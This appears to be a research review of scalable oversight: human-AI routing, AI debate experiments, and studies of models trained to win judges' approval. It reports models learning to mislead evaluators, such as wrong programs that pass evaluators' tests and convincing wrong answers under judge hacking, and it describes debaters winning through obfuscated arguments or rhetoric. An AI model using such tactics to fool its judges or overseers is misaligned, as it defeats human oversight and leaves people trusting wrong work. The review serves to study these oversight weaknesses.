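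Some of the harm came from giving people a weak assistant. On questions that required web searches, Sonnet's suggestions were associated with a fall of 26.3 points, but Sonnet had no web access when it wrote them. On questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help were associated with gains of more than 30 points. The household robot results are more worrying for safety. Unassisted raters correctly rejected 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for those who saw Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for those who had Gemini's tasks.

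### Why routing missed the corrections

To find out when to use people's answers rather than an AI's, Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, method of adjusting that confidence, and pairing of people with an AI. For each combination, they took the routing rule that did best on the test questions. The results still averaged 0.3 points below those of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever had scored higher on each question set.

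That comparison is demanding because a developer needs reference answers to know which source is better on each set. Routing did slightly better than Sonnet alone. One simple rule compared agreement among the three raters with agreement among five attempts by Sonnet, then used the answer from the more consistent group. On the 3,163 test questions, this rule was 67.9% accurate, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%.

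The rules failed partly because an AI can make the same mistake every time. In one group of tasks for household robots, people correctly rejected 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rejected only two that people accepted, so a rule that used people's answers there would have done well. But on 39 unsafe tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so the consistency rule never used the people's answers. Another rule, fitted to Gemini, used Gemini's answer on every question and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

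Shi and colleagues also tried using the content of each question to decide whether it should go to a person or the AI. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding technical sabotage. Shi and colleagues put such patterns into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which assigned the questions. This scored an average of 1.1 points lower than using the AI alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The patterns from the earlier questions had not carried over well enough to be useful.

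### Why the first study succeeded

The table compares the three studies by the AI judge they used. All figures for people are majority votes. The last column covers the 3,163 test questions and the simple consistency rule.

| Who decided | Google's fact-checker | GPT-5-mini | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| AI and people without help | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
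| AI and people with help | 91.3% | 69.3% | 67.4% |

The most important difference is how well people did when the AI was unsure. On the sentences where Google's fact-checker had low confidence, people beat it by 11 points. On the questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, the majority vote of unassisted people was right 35.2% of the time, below the model's 37.7%. Low confidence shows that a question is hard for the AI, but passing it to people helps only if they are more likely than the AI to get it right. A patient rater can often check a factual sentence by finding the right web page, but patience probably helps less with a graduate-level science question.

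The gap in ability cannot explain the results for Sonnet, because people scored almost as well and often made different mistakes. The difficulty was that when Sonnet was uncertain, the task affected whether Sonnet or people were more often right. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where Sonnet's five attempts did not nearly all agree and only Sonnet or only people were right. On cultural knowledge, people were right on 33 of these questions and Sonnet on 17. On reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right on 17 and people on 11. Jain and colleagues had only one kind of task, so a single uncertainty threshold could work for every question.

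The fact-checkers in the successful system also got a different kind of help. They saw evidence, while the people in the two later studies saw possible answers or smaller tasks with some answers filled in. The later results are a reason to avoid showing people answers. But neither later study tested evidence without a verdict, so they don't show whether evidence alone would help people judge deception, science or robot safety.

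Some of the difference also comes from how the researchers measured success. The later studies chose their thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another, a stricter method than Jain and colleagues used. The fact-checking study also collected about six evidence-assisted ratings per sentence, compared with three per question in the later studies. Individual fact-checkers who saw evidence judged 75.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly. If the system had relied on one such rater per sentence, its overall accuracy would have been about 89.8% instead of 91.3%.

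### Research that confirms the AI's answer

If evidence helps people who haven't seen a verdict, it might also help people who have. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias*, a study led by Modulo Research, where Recchia works. They gave participants much more time per question. The team hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

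Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Next, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research and help them check its answer.

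The guiding questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without doing 20 minutes of research.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research was somewhat informative. But many participants treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One wrote that there was no information that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Most non-specialists would not find a flaw in a legal argument in 20 minutes, so finding none is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

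The guiding questions were also mediocre. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly, specialists judged that only 39% of its guiding questions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. An AI that cannot identify its own mistake may also be unable to direct people to it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate this bias from the difficulty of the subjects, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. A group that researched the same questions without seeing the answer might also have found misleading information and become more confident in the wrong option. The participants' first estimates did little to protect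 them from being misled by either the answer or their research, since most people know little about subjects such as Lojban.

Recchia and colleagues also question why help from a model raised accuracy on exam questions from 57.2% to 75.4% in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. When they reanalysed the conversations, they found that people sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5), and did best when they sent none. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

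That strategy can produce a large gain without any checking. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, of which 65% are right. Their score would be

30 + 0.7 × 65 = 75.5%

This is almost exactly what people scored in the experiment. But the strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows, because the person has nothing to add. The number of messages isn't proof that people used the strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on the timed story questions, where participants could not know the answers in advance. The gains there may have come from checking the model's quotations against the text.

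### Help before the work begins

All these experiments gave people help after an AI had produced something to judge. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, gave help earlier. They were concerned that a person who asks an AI to build a website may not know how to describe what they want or check the result. If the AI misunderstands the request at the start, it may do a lot of work before anyone notices.

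The system divides a user's request for a website into a tree of smaller decisions, such as how people log in or how a page displays its contents. At each branch, the user picks from a few options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses these answers to revise the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a detailed list of requirements for the AI that will build the site.

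Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 website projects. For each project, they had a model write a full set of requirements based on a real website, then measured what share of them the system's document captured. With GPT-5, the document captured 67%, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 62% and 57%. The largest relative gain was with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 36% to 55%, which is the paper's headline 54% improvement. But Google's coding tool captured 46% without any conversation, and the system's gain over that tool was only about 19%.

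These results came mainly from a simulated user. The researchers gave a separate model the full requirements and told it to answer as a non-expert would, and another model scored the documents. They compared the simulated user with real users and tested the system with people, but the main figures can't show how many choices in a long series a busy person would consider carefully.

The method addresses a different shortage from the one in the fact-checking and safety studies. An engineer who must approve a payments system could use it to establish before any code is written that a refund should never exceed the original payment. A later reviewer would then have a definite rule to check, but would still need to find out whether 15,000 lines of code follow it. The method is least useful for requirements that the user doesn't understand well enough to choose between the options.

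## Can a person decide between two AIs that argue?

People often go along with a wrong answer when an AI gives them a plausible reason for it. A second AI that attacks the answer might prevent this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned the idea into a game with two AI debaters and a human judge:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
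3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater made the most useful true points.
4. Training rewards each debater for winning, and only one can win.

In one example debate, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had forgotten about the passport and didn't know about the service, but can weigh each point once a debater has raised it. The debaters don't discuss beaches or the weather, because each picks the one reply most likely to win. A debate can therefore be short even if a full comparison of the two places would be very long.

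The same method can settle questions that a judge could never work through alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, and Bob, who can count primes, points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and, at the end, whether that number is prime.

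Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. They offer this as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real debaters aren't perfect.

When people judge, the proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If an AI's opponent can always expose its lies, the AI does best by telling the truth. The researchers leave it to experiments to show where the claim holds. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate? (2019)*, a theoretical paper, points out that a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer in some debates. The judge also needs some evidence that can't be faked. For example, two AIs can't usefully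 debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A team at OpenAI studied debate in late 2019, using people as the debaters because language models could not yet argue well enough. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* that they wanted non-experts to be able to get correct and helpful answers from experts. Their trials exposed two ways a dishonest debater could win, and AISI still lists both as problems to work on.

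One problem was ambiguous language. A debater might call a drug "safe", meaning safe for most people, and later rely on the word as if it meant safe for this patient. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved before the argument showed which meaning the debater would need. Experiments with human debaters can only approximate this remedy, because developers can save a copy of an AI at any point in a debate but can't copy a person.

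The other was the obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. In the debate about primes, Bob could always tell which half of the range contained the error. But suppose Alice presents a 200-step argument for a false conclusion, with exactly one wrong step. Bob knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong, and Alice may not know either. If the judge has time to examine only one step and Bob picks it at random, there is a 99.5% chance that the step is sound and Bob appears to be mistaken.

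Bob could honestly say that each step is probably right but that the argument as a whole is wrong. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the objection doesn't help the judge. If the judge rejects every long argument that draws this objection, they will throw out good ones, and if they accept them all, they will sometimes reward a lie. The honest debater can't fix this problem by trying harder, as they could a poor choice of words.

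*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes different rules. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. The method needs arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. A 200-step chain is far from stable. If each step independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%, but at 99.9% per step it is 82%. The prover would have to find a more stable argument, and some true claims may not have one. AISI lists a trial of this method with human participants among the experiments that still need doing.

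### Stories that the judge can't read

Most later experiments with people have used much simpler questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used the same collection of long stories as the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. They paid 14 freelance writers to write arguments of up to 500 characters for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and to pick supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with each story to choose between the two answers.

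The workers did worst when they had only the story and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments didn't help further, possibly because each writer had argued separately without answering the other side. Parrish and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. One-turn arguments for both sides hadn't helped in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study either.

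Judges in these two experiments could look at the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story that the software verified as genuine. Most of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were students on New York University's debate team.

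The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. The expert argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge knows this may be happening. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The judges' scores show how much a consultant could mislead them. A judge who gave the right answer a probability p scored log₂(p), minus 0.05 for each extra round, so anyone could score −1 by saying 50% at the start and stopping. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies. They were right in 74% of consultancies, but they lost more points through confident mistakes and extra rounds than they gained from their correct answers.

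In consultancies, 52% of judges' errors happened because they never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can quote the missing passage. But in 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of the debate errors, judges had also stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and lied unconvincingly. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). The comparison between human debates and consultancies also has a weakness, because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates began and the group of participants changed over that time.

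Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between AIs helped human judges answer questions about a story they couldn't read. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who questioned the debaters did no better than those who only read a transcript. Those who read debate transcripts were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

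Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, using AI judges. The judges' verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This supports the idea that arguing for the truth is an advantage when an opponent can reply. The result may not hold for human judges, or for AIs much better at deception than GPT-4-Turbo.

The certified quotations probably matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which it was right, and the judge could not tell. Many disputes about research have no agreed text to quote.

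### Judges who already have an opinion

The stories were fiction, so nobody had strong beliefs about them beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people did. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the arguments and cited reference sources. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session.

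Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Mainstream judges had the largest drop with consultancy, from 63.4% to 56.0%. They switched away from a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptics ended at 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance. Debate also led to more accurate probabilities, with an average Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for consultancy (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

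The advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. From the results that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right about 83.9% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37.4% when it didn't. If a consultant were right a fraction p of the time and judges behaved in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.839p + 0.374(1 − p)

This equals debate's 70.1% when p is about 0.70. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would score about 79%, though they could score 90% by accepting every answer it gave. So these experiments don't show that debate beats an ordinary, mostly accurate chatbot. Researchers make the consultant wrong half the time to learn what happens when nobody can assume that an AI is honest.

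#### Correcting mistakes about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used subjects that few people know well, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair. In five experiments with 507 people, each person judged only one pair, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

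People first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers used these answers to form groups in which about half the people started with the correct general belief. People then chose between two more specific statements on the same topic and said how confident they were. They read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 100 words per turn, and chose again. In the consultancy group, people questioned a single copy instead.

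| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, majority of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, confidence-weighted vote of three (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and only four switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 switched to the wrong one, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

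The rise in the score is more impressive than the final 57.6%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the final score isn't clearly better than a coin toss. Some rise was likely even if people switched answers at random, because the group started below 50%. But if the 23 people who switched had been guessing, there would have been about 14 corrections and nine new mistakes. There were actually 19 corrections and four new mistakes, so the debates probably did inform people.

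People who began with the wrong general belief seemed to benefit more. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, while everyone else's rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and the first group still did worse than chance after the debate.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about an air accident in 2000. The evidence is weak. People answering related questions scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance (95% interval 49% to 67%). People who answered the question they had read about scored almost the same, but the difference between the two groups could plausibly have been anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

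In one debate, the debater for the true statement said that Concorde had begun commercial flights in 1976 and that an American ban had kept it off profitable routes. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Judges had no certified quotations, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two unsupported claims. The researchers had written the statements from sources such as NASA but had not asked experts in each field to check them.

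The same debates helped AI judges less. Carro and colleagues tested five large commercial models without giving them any starting beliefs, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The models could often answer correctly without a debate, so they had less room to improve than people did.

### When one side argues more cleverly

Both debaters in Carro and colleagues' study were copies of one model with the same instructions, so neither should have had much of a stylistic advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side a stylistic advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

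They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had believed guilty. The judge hadn't read the story. Both AIs could interpret the facts as they liked but had to stick to those in the story. The researchers then had an AI rewrite one side's arguments in one of four ways:

- It placed information so that an early impression would colour the rest of the argument.
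- It made the argument longer and added another supporting reason.
- It used logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's case.
- It used technical or legal jargon that added nothing of substance.

Each kind of rewriting helped the truthful side in some debates and the untruthful side in others. Each of the 369 judges saw one debate, either rewritten or original, and received an extra $0.50 if they identified the culprit.

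On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In a debate that would otherwise split judges evenly, the truthful side would win about 59% of verdicts if it used such rhetoric and about 41% if its opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which of them work.

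The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and changed no model's verdict in the opposite direction. This selection makes the test more like an attack by an AI that has tried several approaches and kept the best. The test therefore probably overstates the effect of jargon or long-windedness that nobody has selected for persuasiveness.

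After giving their verdicts, only 30% of people could say which side had used the rhetoric, and 11% could name the technique. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them, but because they were asked after the verdict, some may instead have been finding fault with the side they had already rejected.

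Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two. Some or all of the gap could come from two of the stories being easier to solve. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This suggests testing whether it helps to tell judges to focus on physical evidence, though careful judges may already have been more likely to do so.

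#### Putting the two 2026 studies together

In Carro and colleagues' evenly matched debates, people moved towards the truth on balance, but in Liu and colleagues' uneven debates, they moved towards whichever side used the rhetoric, right or wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose that judges who are right 57.6% of the time in an even debate would also shift by 8.6 points towards the side with the rhetoric. They would be right about 66% of the time if the truthful side used it and 49% if the other side did. An advantage in style could therefore erase the debate's entire gain over a coin toss.

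Neither study tested what happens when both sides use manipulative rhetoric. The effects might cancel out, or jargon and false dilemmas might obscure the evidence. Liu and colleagues told their models to use these techniques, so their study doesn't show whether models would learn them from being trained to win debates.

Both studies used judges who had no way to check what the debaters said. The much higher scores of 84% and 88% came from experiments with certified quotations. The questions and judges also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the quotations. Still, a debater who can support a claim with a genuine passage has a way to counter an opponent's fluency. Giving judges evidence to check looks like a more promising way to improve debates than asking them to resist rhetoric that most of them don't notice.

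### Several judges instead of one

A developer could also put each debate before a jury and take the majority verdict. If three jurors are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three jurors are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. When each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%, of the time. If a shared bias leaves each juror right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Larger juries strengthen both effects. With 101 jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time in the first case and about 2% in the second.

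A good average score can hide this danger. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where jurors share a misconception. One juror scores 60% overall. A jury of three scores 62.4%, because it gains more on the first half than it loses on the second. A jury of 101 gets nearly everything right on the first half and nearly everything wrong on the second, so it scores about 51%, which is worse than a single juror even though each juror is right more often than not.

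In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards such blind spots. If so, the share of questions jurors get wrong isn't fixed, because a losing debater has a reason to shift the argument to points where people's intuitions fail. Voudouris recommends juries as a partial remedy when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

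Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards and counting their individual verdicts as votes. A simple majority was right in 45 groups, and a vote weighted by confidence was right in 47. A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting is better. Voting itself may not have helped much either, since the simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individuals in a similar pool after the debate.

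The average also depends heavily on what group members believed at the start. The weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time in the half of the groups where most members had started with the correct general belief, and 44.4% of the time in the half where most had started with the wrong one. The overall figure of 65.3% is the average of the two. A developer whose jurors mostly shared a false belief would get accuracy closer to 44%, and might never find out without reference answers.

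Weighting verdicts by confidence helps only if confident jurors are right more often. In this study they were after debates, when people who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. But consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, so weighting those verdicts could have given more influence to people the consultant had misled.

Letting judges discuss a debate, rather than just counting their votes, did not make people more accurate in a study by Carro and colleagues. Some participants read a debate and then talked in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. When the researchers ran similar discussions among copies of one AI model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer did. Mixed panels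 of different models did better, which is some evidence for choosing judges who think differently.

A jury doesn't protect against rhetoric that works on everyone. Suppose each juror would be right 55% of the time in an even debate, and the untruthful side's rhetoric lowers this to 46.4%, using Liu and colleagues' figure of 8.6 points. The chance that a majority of three jurors is right would then fall by almost 13 points, from 57.5% to 44.6%. The drop would be smaller if the jurors had different weaknesses.

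## What happens when an AI is trained to win its judge's approval?

Most of the experiments described so far tested judges on outputs from models that had not been trained to win the judge's approval. When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, its outputs change and no longer resemble the ones the judge was tested on. The model can win more approval by getting more answers right, or by making mistakes that the judge doesn't notice. The second route is called judge hacking, a term Carro and colleagues use for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's biases.

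Suppose a model can't answer a certain set of questions. Of its answers, 95% are plainly wrong and pass the judge 20% of the time. The other 5% are convincingly wrong and pass 85% of the time. In a test, the judge would approve 23% of these answers and reject the rest, which looks like a decent result. Now suppose each round of training makes a kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often it passes. Convincing answers pass 4.25 times as often as plain ones, so

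ratio of convincing to plain answers after n rounds = (5/95) × 4.25ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Share of answers that are convincing | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 23% |
| 1 | 18% | 32% |
| 2 | 49% | 52% |
| 3 | 80% | 72% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% |

The judge is as good as before, and only the mix of answers has changed. The 23% test result depended mostly on plain mistakes, which training then removed. A test with 100 wrong answers would have included about five convincing ones, too few to show how badly the judge handled them.

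Training works better when the model sometimes knows the answer. Suppose 20% of its answers are right and the judge approves 90% of those, while the wrong answers are split between plain and convincing as before. After five rounds, 87% of the answers are right, but the judge now approves 84% of the remaining wrong ones, just as in the harder case. The model is much better, but a developer who relied on this judge would have almost no way to find the errors it still makes.

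In real training, a learning algorithm can also produce kinds of answer that were not in the original mix, so the 85% may rise too.

### More approval, no more accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested something close to the case where the model can't answer. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems in a format that left it no room to reason, and got about 21% right. The same model judged the answers without an answer key, and training favoured those it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

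The new mistakes also fooled judges not used in the training. Zhou showed the wrong answers to three models from different companies and counted an answer as approved only if all three accepted it. They approved 44% of the wrong answers given before training and 55% of those given after it. When the model was allowed to reason, it got 84% of a similar set of problems right, and after training its approval rate exceeded its accuracy by only nine percentage points. An approval can be false only if the answer is wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the model mostly fails.

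A better judge offers some protection. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against a range of AI judges, also on grade-school maths. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four points in any of the 12 model–judge pairings, and it fell under weak judges. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation between this initial ability, measured by AUROC, and how far training fooled the judge was −0.69. With so few pairings, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

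Initial discrimination was still a rough guide. These three judges are about the same size, and Wang trained the same model against each of them:

| Judge | AUROC before training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

A developer who tested the Llama and OLMo judges on ordinary answers would have found them almost equal. Even the Qwen judge, the best of the three, came to accept nearly half of the wrong answers. One wrong answer it accepted, written by a slightly larger model for a problem about three children's drawings, was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

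### Does it work on people?

Zhou and Wang tested only AI judges. The best-known experiment with people is older. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained. The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems.

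Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right. They could see the story, the model's choice and its argument. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

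Their verdicts were not the training signal. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to earlier human judgements of the same kind of question and the other to people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
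|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models hardly improved at either task. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

Evaluators made more mistakes judging the programs that the model wrote after training, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied even more on testing.

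#### A fault in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of this. During training, the code cut off each story after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length, so for most questions the model's input didn't include the passage it needed. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

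When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the general reward model and used a model that could read whole stories, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that many developers have to shorten texts in this way, and that people with limited time can't check a long article either.

The story results are therefore a fair illustration of what happens when a model can't know the answer and its judge can't check, but poor evidence about training in which the model could succeed honestly. The faults weaken the programming results less. The code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect. But the programming results come from ten students, and the increase in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

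Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models improved at the task, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the other models' errors convincing.

### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

Reward models like these are fitted to people's choices, and those choices may be less settled than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants pick the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had previously found it in people choosing between photographs of faces.

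One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information".

Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness. The swap also came after the choice, so it doesn't prove the choice was wrong. The result still shows that a sensible written reason is weak evidence that a rater had that reason, or even that preference. Developers who ask for explanations as a quality check should not expect them to reveal careless choices.

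To measure how much damage unreliable choices could do, Wu then reversed some of the labels in a public set of human preferences. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. But the average gap between the rewards for the better and worse answers shrank steadily as more labels were reversed. For a small reward model, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed, and for a larger one, it halved at 33%. Errors in the closest comparisons did far more harm than the same number in easy ones, and a rater's preference is likely to be weakest in close comparisons.

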